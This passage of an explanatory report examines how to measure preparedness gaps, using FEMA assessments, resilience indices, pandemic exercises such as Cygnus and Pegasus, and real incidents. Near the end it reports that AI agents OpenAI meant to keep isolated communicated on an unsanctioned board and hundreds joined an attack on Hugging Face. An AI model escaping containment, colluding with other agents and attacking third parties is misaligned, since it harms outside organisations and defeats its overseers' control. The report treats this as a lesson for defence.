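| --- | --- |
| Name the hazard | Hackers shut down the regional electricity grid for 72 hours in January |
| Estimate the impact | 100,000 people live in homes whose heating needs electricity. About 5 per cent of them have nowhere else to go, so 5,000 people need shelter |
| Set a capability target | Shelter 5,000 people within 24 hours, and keep the shelters open for 4 days |
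| Assess present capability | The city can shelter 1,500 people within 24 hours |
| State the shortfall | 5,000 − 1,500 = 3,500 people, so the city meets 30 per cent of its target |

The first three steps belong to the THIRA and the last two to the SPR.

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. The city has six school halls with beds for 500 people each, which suggests that it can shelter 3,000. But it has trained staff for only four halls, and only three halls have generators. A hall without a generator would be as cold as the houses people had left. So the true capability is the smallest of the three limits:

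min(3,000 beds, 2,000 staffed places, 1,500 heated places) = 1,500

This assumes that the staff go to the halls with generators. An official who counted only beds would report that the city meets 60 per cent of its target, which is twice the true figure. The same mistake makes layers of defence look stronger than they are. The city needs to know how many people it can shelter after the grid has failed, and the number it can shelter on an ordinary day is a poor guide to this.

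The breakdown also shows what to fund. Generators for the other three halls would raise the capability only to 2,000, because the city would then run out of staff. Training more staff would raise it to 3,000, and after that the city would need more halls. FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment* has communities sort their gaps into planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises, which should stop a city from spending its whole budget on equipment.

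The deadline matters as much as the number of people. If volunteers from another region could arrive on the second day and open more buildings, the city might shelter 4,000 people within 48 hours, but 3,500 people would still spend the first night in the cold.

FEMA also has communities record how much capability they lost, built and sustained over the past year. This is useful because a gap can grow even when the hazard hasn't changed. According to FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report*, communities in Region 10 (the Pacific Northwest and Alaska) reported a 31 per cent fall during 2023 in their ability to house people temporarily somewhere other than a shared shelter.

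### Targets that measure paperwork

To make results comparable, FEMA gives communities standard sentences with blanks to fill in. The State of Oregon's *2023 Oregon Capability Assessment Questions* (2023) contains a completed example. Every two years, the state aims to update all the emergency plans that set out the roles of 33 partner organisations across 36 jurisdictions. If it had updated the plans for 27 jurisdictions, it would have met 75 per cent of the target, leaving a gap of nine.

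The shortfall is easy to calculate, but the target measures whether people have updated their plans, not whether the plans would work. A missing plan for the largest city also counts the same as one for the smallest county.

Cybersecurity has the same problem. In FEMA's *2019 THIRA/SPR Target Reporting Requirements Matrix*, the standard cybersecurity target starts with how often the authorities review and update their arrangements for cyber incidents. A state could do this every year, report no shortfall and still take three weeks to restore water after an attack. FEMA itself defines a target as a goal to manage the impact of a hazard within a desired time. "Restore water to 90 per cent of households within 5 days of a cyberattack" would fit that definition much better. It would also be harder to meet and more expensive to check, which may be why the standard target is written as it is.

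The method can also cover a whole country. For a national assessment in 2019, FEMA (2020) chose the nine scenarios, both natural and human-caused, that would most challenge the nation. It developed 29 standard measures of impact, such as the number of deaths or of people needing shelter, and settled on 22 targets. It called this an initial effort. Nine scenarios can't cover everything, and a technology that changes every few months could easily create a threat they don't include.

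### How far to trust self-reported gaps

In 2023, communities met an average of 59 per cent of their targets for mass care (food, water, shelter and similar help for survivors). Mass care, housing and the protection of natural and cultural resources were the three weakest capabilities in FEMA's results. Communities did best at understanding what was happening in an emergency, assessing their risks and communicating with each other.

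An average of 59 per cent could mean that every community met 59 per cent of its target, or that half met the whole target and the other half met 18 per cent. The difference matters because in the second case the strong communities could help the weak ones, unless the disaster hit them all. The second case is probably closer to the truth. In a review that followed the Los Angeles wildfires of early 2025, GAO found that capability levels varied widely among the states whose assessments it analysed.

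A bigger problem is that communities assess their own progress. Riecker (2025), in *2024 National Preparedness Report*, a blog post about the FEMA report, calls a community's estimate of how much of its target it has met "often the most subjective (and sometimes smoke and mirrors)" part of the process. The city in the example could double its result from 30 to 60 per cent by cutting its target to 2,500 people, without keeping anyone else warm. Grants could encourage communities to understate or overstate their results, because a low score shows that a community needs money and a rising score shows that it spent the last grant well. The percentage should therefore always come with the target and the reasoning behind it.

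For shocks from technology, the most serious limitation of FEMA's report may be that it leaves out the preparedness of the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, which it treats as beyond its scope. Yet communities have named cyberattacks as one of the most likely hazards every year since 2019, and a power company is mainly responsible for resisting a cyberattack on its systems and repairing the damage. A state can report accurately on its own emergency plans and know very little about how quickly power would be restored.

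The rankings are also hard to interpret. Communities called cyberattacks the most stressful hazard for their capabilities from 2020 to 2022, but in 2023 cyberattacks fell behind earthquakes and hurricanes. Cybersecurity may have improved, or officials may have become more worried about earthquakes, and the ranking doesn't show which.

Gaps can persist for years after they are measured. In an older report, GAO found that jurisdictions had consistently rated disaster housing and cybersecurity in the lowest category since 2013, and that FEMA had not yet worked out the steps the country needed to take to address such gaps. Ten years after those first ratings, housing was still among the weakest capabilities, and recovery, the area that includes housing, was getting the least grant money.

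### Indicators for a whole society

The target method needs a detailed scenario and people who know how many generators there are. That is a lot to ask for a whole country, especially when nobody knows which AI-assisted attack will come first. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, by Gandhi and colleagues, uses indicators instead. It sorts them into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and applies them to two kinds of attack that advanced AI could make easier. The main ones are:

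| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | Use of the internet and online banking, number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality, population density, presence of terrorist groups, availability of weapons materials |
| Coping capacity | Incident response, number of security professionals, how many systems have the latest patches | Emergency plans, disease surveillance, stockpiles of medicines, training for first responders |
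| Adaptive capacity | Supply of future specialists, security standards, software that is secure by design | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term health planning, public preparedness |

Some background conditions, such as income, the competence of the state and political stability, count towards vulnerability to both.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that both governments and AI developers could use the results. If a country is weak against cyberattacks, a developer might make its model refuse more hacking requests there. They left out loss of control of AI systems because the definitions were not developed enough to measure a society's capacity against it. They describe their choice of indicators as only an illustration.

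The choice matters a lot. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, and cost the country more than A$1 billion. This was a common-cause failure, but none of the framework's cyber indicators directly measures how many organisations depend on the same supplier. A high score on one of them, the rate at which people install patches, may even indicate greater exposure to this shock, because computers that missed the update were unaffected.

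### The Australian trial

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Australia did better than the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on infant mortality, an indicator of general health, with 3.2 deaths per 1,000 births against 4.0. It did worse on hospital beds, with 2.5 per 1,000 people against 4.6, and on cyber incidents, which had affected 30.5 per cent of its businesses with ten or more employees, against about 19.5 per cent across the OECD.

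The trial suggested that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, its screening of purchases that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, its training for attacks with those weapons, its cyber workforce and the government's cybersecurity. But Gandhi and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether Australia's resilience was adequate, because they had not defined an ideal state or collected comparable scores from other countries. They didn't try to calculate an overall score.

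Many of their sources were rankings, and a country can rank well and still have a large gap. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index in the same year that only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the cybersecurity practices required of them. The Global Health Security Index (GHSI), which rates countries' readiness for epidemics, places Australia second in the world for oversight of research that could also help someone make weapons, but Australia scored 50 per cent and had no requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale.

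The figure of 15 per cent is probably the most useful in the trial because the government had set a target. It had decided which practices its own bodies must follow, so 85 per cent of them clearly have a gap. Nobody has decided how many hospital beds Australia needs for a biological attack, so the figure of 2.5 per 1,000 people can only be compared with figures from other countries, which may also have too few beds.

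Comparing cities by hospital beds per person can mislead, because the city with more beds may have fewer free. Suppose two cities each have a million people, and a chemical attack leaves 600 people in each needing a hospital bed. City A has 2,500 beds, but 90 per cent are occupied, leaving 250 free. City B has 4,600 beds, but 95 per cent are occupied, leaving 230 free. If neither city can free any more, A's gap is 350 beds and B's is 370.

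Other indicators in the trial were weaker still. The trial used the number of software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals, though most developers don't work in cybersecurity. Australia scored 100 per cent for its epidemiology workforce because it had at least one field epidemiologist per 200,000 people, which is a low bar for a fast-moving outbreak. The table of results also includes a B-minus from Claude, apparently the AI model, for how well Australia's plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents compares with NATO standards. The trial was exploratory, and it is mainly useful for showing which data a country would have to start collecting.

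### Combining indicators into one score

Politicians and donors often want a single number. The INFORM Risk Index, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre produces with UN agencies and other partners, gives one for a country's risk of a humanitarian crisis. It doesn't cover AI or cyberattacks, but anyone building a similar index for them would face the same choices. INFORM scores each country from 0 to 10 on hazard and exposure (H), vulnerability (V) and lack of coping capacity (C), where 10 is worst, and takes the geometric mean:

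R = (H × V × C)^(1/3)

For scores of 6, 4 and 8, R is the cube root of 192, or about 5.8. If the country cuts its lack of coping capacity from 8 to 4 by investing in its emergency services, R falls to the cube root of 96, or about 4.6.

Halving any one of the three scores multiplies R by the cube root of a half, about 0.79, which cuts R by about 21 per cent. The formula multiplies its terms, as the model of three defence layers did, but then takes the cube root to return the result to a scale of 0 to 10. The score is useful for ranking countries, but it is not a probability, so a score of 6 doesn't mean a country is twice as likely to have a disaster as one with a score of 3.

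The geometric mean has an advantage over an ordinary average, which is that a country with no hazard at all gets a risk of zero however poor its hospitals are. The drawback is that a low score on one component can hide a terrible score on another. Compare two countries with invented scores:

| | Hazard and exposure | Vulnerability | Lack of coping capacity | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
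| Country A | 2 | 2 | 10 | 3.4 |
| Country B | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Country A after a new hazard | 8 | 2 | 10 | 5.4 |
| Country B after a new hazard | 8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The first two rows have the same risk, though Country A has no ability to cope. That makes little difference while hazards stay low. If a new technology pushes the hazard up to 8 in both places, Country A becomes much riskier than Country B. This is a serious worry for hacking or engineered pathogens, because the hazard could rise within a year, while a country with no emergency service would need many years to build one.

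The same thing can happen inside a component. Suppose lack of coping capacity is a simple average of scores for police, fire service, communications and hospitals. Scores of 4, 4, 4 and 4 give an average of 4, and so do scores of 2, 2, 2 and 10, where the 10 means that the hospitals don't function. The improvement from 8 to 4 in the INFORM example could therefore have left the country without functioning hospitals.

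Averaging makes sense when one capacity can make up for another, as good sprinklers might for a shortage of fire engines. But beds, staff and generators can't replace each other, so the shelter example used the smallest of the three numbers. Their average would have been about 2,170 people, 670 of whom would have had no heated place to sleep. A sensible index would at least publish the worst component next to the total.

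### Testing an index against COVID-19

An indicator is useful only if it is related to what happens in a real shock. The GHSI had an unusually good test because it was published in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, had scored 195 countries from 0 to 100. The scores covered each country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, its health system, its compliance with international norms, and its wider political and economic risks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th.

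By the end of 2021, the United States had reported roughly 2,500 COVID-19 deaths per million people, and New Zealand about 10. The pattern extended beyond a few countries. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the index's rankings with the early results of OECD countries and found that the rankings did not predict them. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken, Chin and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher scores tended to have more reported cases and deaths.

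Taken literally, this would mean that preparing for epidemics makes them worse, which is hard to believe. There are two more likely explanations. Countries with good laboratories and reliable death records count more of their deaths. Countries with high scores also tend to be rich and therefore old, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. Here is how the two effects could combine in two imaginary countries of 10 million people each:

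| | Well prepared, older country | Poorly prepared, younger country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths that the country reported | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| Actual excess deaths | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Deaths to expect from its age structure | 24,000 | 7,850 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.83 | 1.53 |

Excess deaths are deaths above the number in a normal period, so they include people who died of COVID-19 without a test. Expected deaths are calculated by applying one reference country's death rates to each population. These rates are 0.5 per 1,000 for people under 65 and 10 per 1,000 for older people, who make up 20 per cent of the prepared country's population and 3 per cent of the other's. The prepared country's reported death rate is six times the other's. Correcting for under-reporting reduces this to less than double, and correcting for age as well reduces it to about half.

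Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made this kind of correction with real data in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They adjusted the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimates of excess deaths for age, and included national income in the analysis because rich countries can afford both better preparation and better treatment. After these adjustments, countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality. The link also held for several of the index's categories, including prevention, detection and response.

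This result deserves more weight than the early rankings, but there are good reasons for caution. The link did not appear when the team used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported deaths. Many poor countries lack complete death records, so researchers have to estimate deaths there with a statistical model. If the model relies partly on features such as the quality of health care, it can create some of the correlation that researchers later find. Several members of the team, including Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, had also worked on the index, so it would be good to have the same result from people with no stake in the index.

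*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), another careful analysis, however, found no clear link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the chance that an infected person died. It covered 177 countries and adjusted for factors such as age. Countries where people trusted the government and each other did have fewer infections. A country with excellent laboratories may still do badly if people ignore the advice they produce.

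The early studies show that a high rank didn't guarantee few reported deaths, which is a fair criticism of anyone who read the ranking as a forecast. They don't establish that the capacities were useless, because the reported deaths weren't comparable between countries. The adjusted studies are a better test of whether preparation helped, but they still can't show that it caused the lower mortality. A well-governed country might score highly and also close its borders at the right moment, and the border closure could be what saved people.

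None of these studies can show how much good a particular investment did, such as a new laboratory. To find out, researchers would have to compare countries that built one with similar countries that didn't, over several outbreaks. They could also compare each capacity with the outcome it affects most directly. A surveillance score should predict how quickly a country finds its first cases better than it predicts deaths two years later, when vaccines, politics and new variants have also affected the toll. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) tried something like this early in the pandemic, and found that the GHSI didn't correlate with how quickly countries detected the disease either. However, they used the overall score, which combines surveillance with many things that have little to do with finding the first case.

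The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because all 195 countries in the index faced the same virus. Island borders and a young population helped countries during COVID-19, but a pathogen that mainly killed children would have produced a different ranking. For AI-assisted attacks, researchers don't have even one worldwide event to check their indicators against.

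## Finding gaps through exercises and real incidents

An organisation can find out whether its defences would work in a worldwide disaster by staging a shock or studying a smaller one that has already happened. Indicators count the parts of a response, such as beds and trained staff, but only a live test shows whether the parts work together. The imaginary city that wanted to shelter 5,000 people could have enough heated halls and still leave people in the cold, because the only official authorised to open them is abroad, or because staff get their instructions by mobile phone and the masts have lost power.

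Suppose a response needs people, authority, supplies and communications, and each works in 90 per cent of emergencies. With these same four rates, the whole response works in 60 per cent of emergencies if the failures never coincide, about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) if they are independent, and 90 per cent if they always coincide.

### Forms of exercise

In a *tabletop exercise*, people sit in a room and talk through an imaginary crisis. NMRTC Twentynine Palms, a US Navy medical command, held one about a bird flu that had begun to spread between people. The command has arrangements to divert patients to other hospitals, but the discussion showed that a pandemic could fill those hospitals at the same time. Talking was enough to find that gap, but it doesn't test whether people can do what they say they would, such as isolate a patient.

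In a *functional drill*, people have to do the job. Between December 2015 and May 2016, people posing as patients with measles or MERS (a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus) tested 49 emergency departments in New York City. In 95 drills, 19 of the hospitals failed at least once. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 88 per cent of the drills in which they learned the patient's travel history, and in only 21 per cent of the others. Some of that difference may arise because careful staff do both, but asking about travel is an easy habit to improve.

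A drill can also expose a misleading indicator. CIDRAP's *Using fake avian flu patients, researchers show need for faster action*, a news brief from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports on surprise drills with fake bird flu patients. Facilities screened for symptoms in 93 per cent of cases but asked about exposure to bird flu in only 10 per cent. An inspector who recorded only whether staff screened for symptoms would have rated the facilities too highly.

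A *stress test* compares the effect of a severe shock with a preset tolerance for disruption. Bank regulators use them to see whether banks could survive a deep recession. For the waterworks, the shock is a 72-hour power cut, and the tolerance might be that no household goes without water for more than 24 hours. If the generator has 8 hours of fuel and the water tower then lasts another 10, the taps run dry after 18 hours and stay dry for 54, which is 30 hours over the tolerance. A fuel delivery at hour 30 would cut the outage to 12 hours, and the waterworks would pass.

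A live test could show whether a fuel delivery would arrive, since the supplier may have promised the same lorry to a hospital.

### Designing an exercise that can fail

Organisers have to decide before the exercise what would count as failure, or they will be tempted to call any result a success. They should also remove something the plan relies on, such as the main phone network or the engineer who knows the system best. Some drills should be unannounced, and people from outside the organisation should record who did what and when.

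Not all exercises have this spirit. The World Health Organization article *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) describes Exercise Polaris II, in which more than 600 experts from 26 countries and areas practised for a pandemic over two days in April 2026. It probably helped people meet the colleagues they would need in a crisis, but presenting an exercise as a chance to "showcase" capacities doesn't encourage anyone to report a failure.

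Passing one exercise is weak evidence that a service is ready. A service that would fail in one emergency out of five has an 80 per cent chance of passing any one realistic exercise. To be 95 per cent confident that a service fails less often than this, we would need to see it pass 14 independent exercises in a row, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 4 per cent. No country is likely to hold 14 national pandemic exercises in quick succession. A single failure is much more informative, because it shows a problem that could recur. National exercises are therefore better for finding gaps than for certifying that a country is ready.

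### Exercise Cygnus

The UK held Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016, and Public Health England's report on it appears in *Annex B* (2020). More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the health services, six prisons and eight local resilience forums (partnerships of local public services). The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine, but it had not arrived.

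Cygnus was a command post exercise, which falls between a tabletop and a drill. As far as possible, participants worked from their usual places, phoned and emailed each other, and held meetings in real time. They did not move real patients. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

Public Health England concluded that the command structures were sound, but that the country's plans, policies and capability were insufficient for a severe pandemic. Demand exceeded local capacity in hospitals, social care and the handling of the dead. The NHS proposed to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that the care system could support them. Counting the beds the NHS could free would not have revealed this problem, because the limit was in social care.

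Organisations also planned for different levels of staff absence. The organisers asked them to assume that 30 to 35 per cent of staff would be absent at any one time. NHS representatives thought the figure could reach 40 per cent, because many of their staff had people to care for, and the Department for Work and Pensions used 50 per cent. An office of 1,000 people would have at least 650 at work on the first assumption and 500 on the last. Each plan might have been reasonable by itself, but the differences mattered because the organisations depended on each other.

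Some plans named bodies that no longer existed. Others had never been written down and were known only to people who had worked on the 2009 swine flu pandemic. There were also too few specialists. One participant pointed out that Public Health England could send managers to the eight forums taking part but couldn't have sent them to every forum in a real pandemic. The exercise therefore made the agency look better staffed than it was.

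Communication went badly at the national level. On the first day, participants decided to consider population-based triage, which rations hospital care partly by who is likely to benefit, but they had no strategy for explaining this to the public. NHS England announced that it was suspending all planned surgery because of the fictional "swan flu", while a regional office of Public Health England posted that the UK was "well prepared" for it.

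Some of the failures may have come from the exercise itself. The devolved governments felt left out of key decisions, such as the release of the antiviral drug Relenza, but the organisers had dropped the usual meeting of the four health ministers for logistical reasons. Some staff used plans that were only months old or still in draft, so a failure could mean that the plan was bad or that nobody had trained for it. But most of the local forums had revised and practised their plans shortly beforehand, which they could not have done in a real pandemic. The exercise also had no rolling news coverage, and participants mostly guessed how the public would react.

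The starting point mattered more than any of this. Cygnus began in the seventh week of its imagined pandemic, when the virus had already spread everywhere. Participants therefore had no reason to ask how they might have contained it, and the exercise could not reveal gaps in containment. The government confirmed, in a statement reproduced on the parliamentary proceedings website Parallel Parliament (2020), that the organisers did not design Cygnus to consider other kinds of pandemic or to find ways to prevent widespread transmission.

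Officials did act on some of the results. They drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, and according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*, this formed the basis of the emergency coronavirus law of 2020. In September 2018, health officials held a follow-up exercise called Pica on family doctors and other primary care, which Cygnus had left out. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published the report on Pica. The government claims in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* to have "taken forward" actions on all 22 recommendations, which could mean that the actions were completed or only begun.

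### Crimson Contagion

The United States ran a similar test in stages three years later (City of Chicago, 2019). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held a tabletop exercise for its own staff in January 2019. Chicago and Illinois held theirs in April, and federal agencies and participating states met for a seminar in May. The main functional exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from 13 to 16 August. Local, state and federal bodies took part, along with companies and charities.

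In the scenario, the bird flu H7N9 could now spread steadily between people, and travellers had brought it from China. Planners forecast that 110 million Americans would fall ill and 586,000 would die.

Many of the gaps were about authority and money. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) found that the laws putting HHS in charge of the federal response were insufficient and partly in conflict, and that HHS lacked dedicated funds for a severe pandemic. States were unsure how to ask the federal government for supplies, and the country couldn't make enough of the protective equipment and medicines it would need. A national conference call did help federal agencies coordinate their public messages, after some technical trouble at the start.

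The final version, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19. The exercise was realistic and found important gaps, but it came too late to close most of them. The five months between the exercise and the first case might have been enough to write a standard form for requesting supplies, but hardly enough to build factories or change the law.

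### Gaps that stayed open

The UK had more than three years between Cygnus and COVID-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, took evidence under oath about how the country had prepared. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concludes that the UK was "ill prepared" for a catastrophic emergency of any kind. At a National Security Council committee meeting on pandemic flu in February 2017, Theresa May, then prime minister, called it the greatest risk the country faced. The committee agreed on further work, including on measures to control transmission. According to Hallett, nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus, that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient.

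The clearest case is Alice, a smaller exercise that health officials held in February 2016. The scenario began with three MERS patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. A coronavirus causes MERS, so the exercise was much closer to COVID-19 than any flu exercise. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before, and whether isolation should be voluntary.

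Exercise Alice produced 12 actions. They included a plan for a diagnostic test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department was responsible for assigning each action to somebody but never did. Its most senior official told the inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of the actions. Nobody completed the briefing paper on South Korea or the planning for quarantine.

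A briefing paper costs very little, so lack of money is a poor explanation. It is more likely that nobody was responsible for the action. Some of the gaps had also been known since June 2003, when an exercise held after the SARS outbreak drew attention to contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes.

It is harder to say how much harm these failures caused. South Korea and Taiwan found and isolated early COVID-19 cases quickly, but they had built laboratories and procedures after real outbreaks, and a written report alone would not have had the same effect in Britain. Hallett claims only that better preparation might have avoided some of the suffering and financial cost. The health department admitted in September 2020 that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had understood the Asian response more fully.

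The gap also persisted because other evidence was reassuring. Hallett notes that the government could point to the UK's high rank on the Global Health Security Index, and that the only answer to "prepared for what?" would have been to carry out a 2011 flu strategy. That strategy aimed mainly to manage the casualties of a pandemic, not to prevent them. Cygnus partly tested how well the country could meet that aim, so even a perfect result would have left it without a plan for containment.

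The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness. Regular exercises alone would not have got the 12 actions from Exercise Alice completed. Each finding needs a named owner, a deadline and a second test to see whether the fix worked, and an independent body could at least check that these are in place.

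### Exercise Pegasus

The government's next large test was Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. National Health Executive, a trade magazine, calls it the UK's largest pandemic simulation, with every government department taking part. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Most enteroviruses cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. The three exercise days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation (ministerial statement, Parallel Parliament, 2025). Participants therefore had to make decisions at the stages Cygnus had skipped, and about a disease other than flu.

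The UK government planned a fourth phase of Exercise Pegasus, on recovery, for summer 2026. Most exercises include little practice of recovery, perhaps because it is slow and less dramatic than a crisis committee. A minister told the Lords that interim findings had gone into the draft of a new pandemic strategy (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That strategy, the *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, has since replaced the 2011 one, and in it the government promises the full Pegasus findings for winter 2026.

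The new strategy includes better services for mass testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of laboratory chemicals and equipment, and common data standards. These are sensible responses to gaps that COVID-19 exposed. But the strategy also draws on the pandemic and the inquiry, so it doesn't show which of these gaps Pegasus revealed, or how large they were. Until the full findings appear, there is no public evidence that the UK would contain a new virus better than it did in 2020.

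### Role-play about advanced AI

Organisers have few past disasters on which to model an AI crisis, so they have to invent more of the scenario. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which include a 2026 scenario called Cyber Surprise, are set around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Such role-play can reveal which facts decision-makers ask for and can't get, which powers they wrongly believe they have, and which questions they can't settle before time runs out.

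An exercise can't estimate how likely the crisis is, because the crisis happens in every session. It also isn't much good for predicting what real leaders would do. If three groups out of four chose to shut down a data centre, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all such groups that would do so runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. Even that range assumes that the groups are a random sample of the people who would be in charge, and that players who risk nothing behave like officials who might be blamed for a blackout.

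### Real incidents as tests of response

A real incident is an unscripted test of the response, in which the people involved have something to lose. The dates of its events show how long each part of the response took.

One example is the intrusion into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access happened in June 2026, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government received word on 10 September. The first two dates are only months, but they are enough to put limits on the delays:

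| Delay | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From access to OpenAI's awareness (detection) | 32 days | 91 days |
| From OpenAI's awareness to telling the government (notification) | 10 days | 40 days |
| From access to telling the government | 72 days | 101 days |

The two delays need different remedies. Better monitoring would shorten the first, while the second depends on whether a company has a duty to report, knows whom to call and is willing to call before it has all the facts. European data-protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator. By that standard, used here only for comparison, the notification was 7 to 37 days late.

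Detection was probably the larger problem, but the dates are too imprecise to prove it. If the access happened on 30 June and OpenAI noticed on 1 August, detection took 32 days and notification took 40. Incident reports should give exact dates, because a month's uncertainty can change which delay looks worse.

The break-in at Hugging Face tested containment. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. In the meantime, Hugging Face could defend its own systems but couldn't switch off agents that another company was running.

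OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated during an evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later investigated and found that about 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack. A map of defences would have shown the isolation as a working barrier. An exercise in which staff had, say, an hour to find and stop a group of misbehaving agents might have shown in advance that the isolation didn't work.

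### What incidents leave out

People can study only the incidents they know about, and these are not typical. Suppose 60 noisy intrusions and 40 quiet ones happen in a year. If defenders discover 90 per cent of the noisy ones and 10 per cent of the quiet ones, they will have 54 noisy cases and 4 quiet ones to learn from. Quiet intrusions make up 40 per cent of the total but only 7 per cent of the known cases, so the defenders will probably spend too much on the noisy kind. Their average time to detection will also look too short, because it leaves out undetected intrusions.

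The same *survivorship bias* affects which victims publish their lessons. Hugging Face had skilled staff and recovered, but a small hospital that loses its records may have no one who can reconstruct what happened.

*Hindsight bias* makes past warnings look clearer than they were. Cygnus alone produced 22 lessons, and the ones that mattered are easy to pick out once the pandemic has arrived. PoliticsHome quotes a former senior government source saying that people always find the previous outbreak easier to handle than the next. This is a reasonable defence of ranking flu first, since flu had caused earlier pandemics. It is a weaker defence of having no plan for anything else, because the World Health Organization listed coronaviruses as a research priority in 2017 and added an unknown "Disease X" in 2018. It doesn't excuse Alice's unassigned actions, because officials had written them down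 in 2016 and no hindsight is needed to judge the department by them.

Organisations can partly protect themselves against hindsight bias by writing down which failures they expect before an exercise, and by recording during an incident what people knew when they made each decision. Reviewers can then tell a bad decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly.

Finally, people tend to prepare for the last shock. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was mild for most people, and Hallett found that it left British governments feeling safer than they were. After the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, England set up four centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each. Eight beds were enough for a few imported cases like those the UK had just seen, but not for an epidemic.

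Exercises are more useful when they vary the scenario, as Pegasus did by using an enterovirus. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) argues that what participants learned will apply to a range of diseases. That seems right for sharing data and deciding who is in charge, which almost any pandemic would require. It is less convincing for closing schools, because the right decision depends on whether the disease spreads among children and how badly it harms them. Organisers can find out which lessons carry over by testing the same plan against two very different shocks. They can then start by fixing whatever fails in both.

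## Gaps in software and essential infrastructure

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP led governments in Europe, Asia and Australia to switch off some of their websites. PHP is free software, a programming language that web servers use to build web pages, and about 70 per cent of websites depend on it. The emergency tested shared software on a far larger scale than any exercise could, and the gaps it exposed probably exist in many other systems.

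### The PHP emergency

Researchers named the two flaws PHP2Shell. Either could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains how one of them works. When PHP runs out of memory, it stops its current task and runs a clean-up routine. If it was partway through building a piece of data, the unfinished data stays in memory, and the clean-up routine treats it as complete. An attacker can send a crafted request that influences this data and makes the server run their code.

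In 2024, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had already paid the security company Quarkslab to look for flaws like this in a two-month audit of PHP. The budget covered only the most critical components, according to *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) from the PHP Foundation, which funds PHP's developers. The auditors found 27 issues, 17 of which affected security. PHP Architect's *PHP Security in 2025* (2025) lists the parts that got priority, such as the code that handles database connections and passwords.

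Signs of the memory problem came to light despite this narrow scope, so the scope does not fully explain the emergency. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない*, a Japanese account of the Foundation's own review, a developer noticed the signs while fixing what the audit had found. Mihail Kirov, who used to work at Quarkslab, remembers it differently in an interview relayed by Hindustan Times. He says his team found a flaw with the same root cause and the Foundation received a warning. By both accounts, people at PHP knew about the problem two years before the emergency.

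They left it alone because nobody had shown how to attack it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks. Some fixes would have broken existing programs or created new ways to crash a server, and others would have required changes to other people's extensions. The security team wanted everyone to agree on one option, but they never did. The Foundation later called this a "structural failure".

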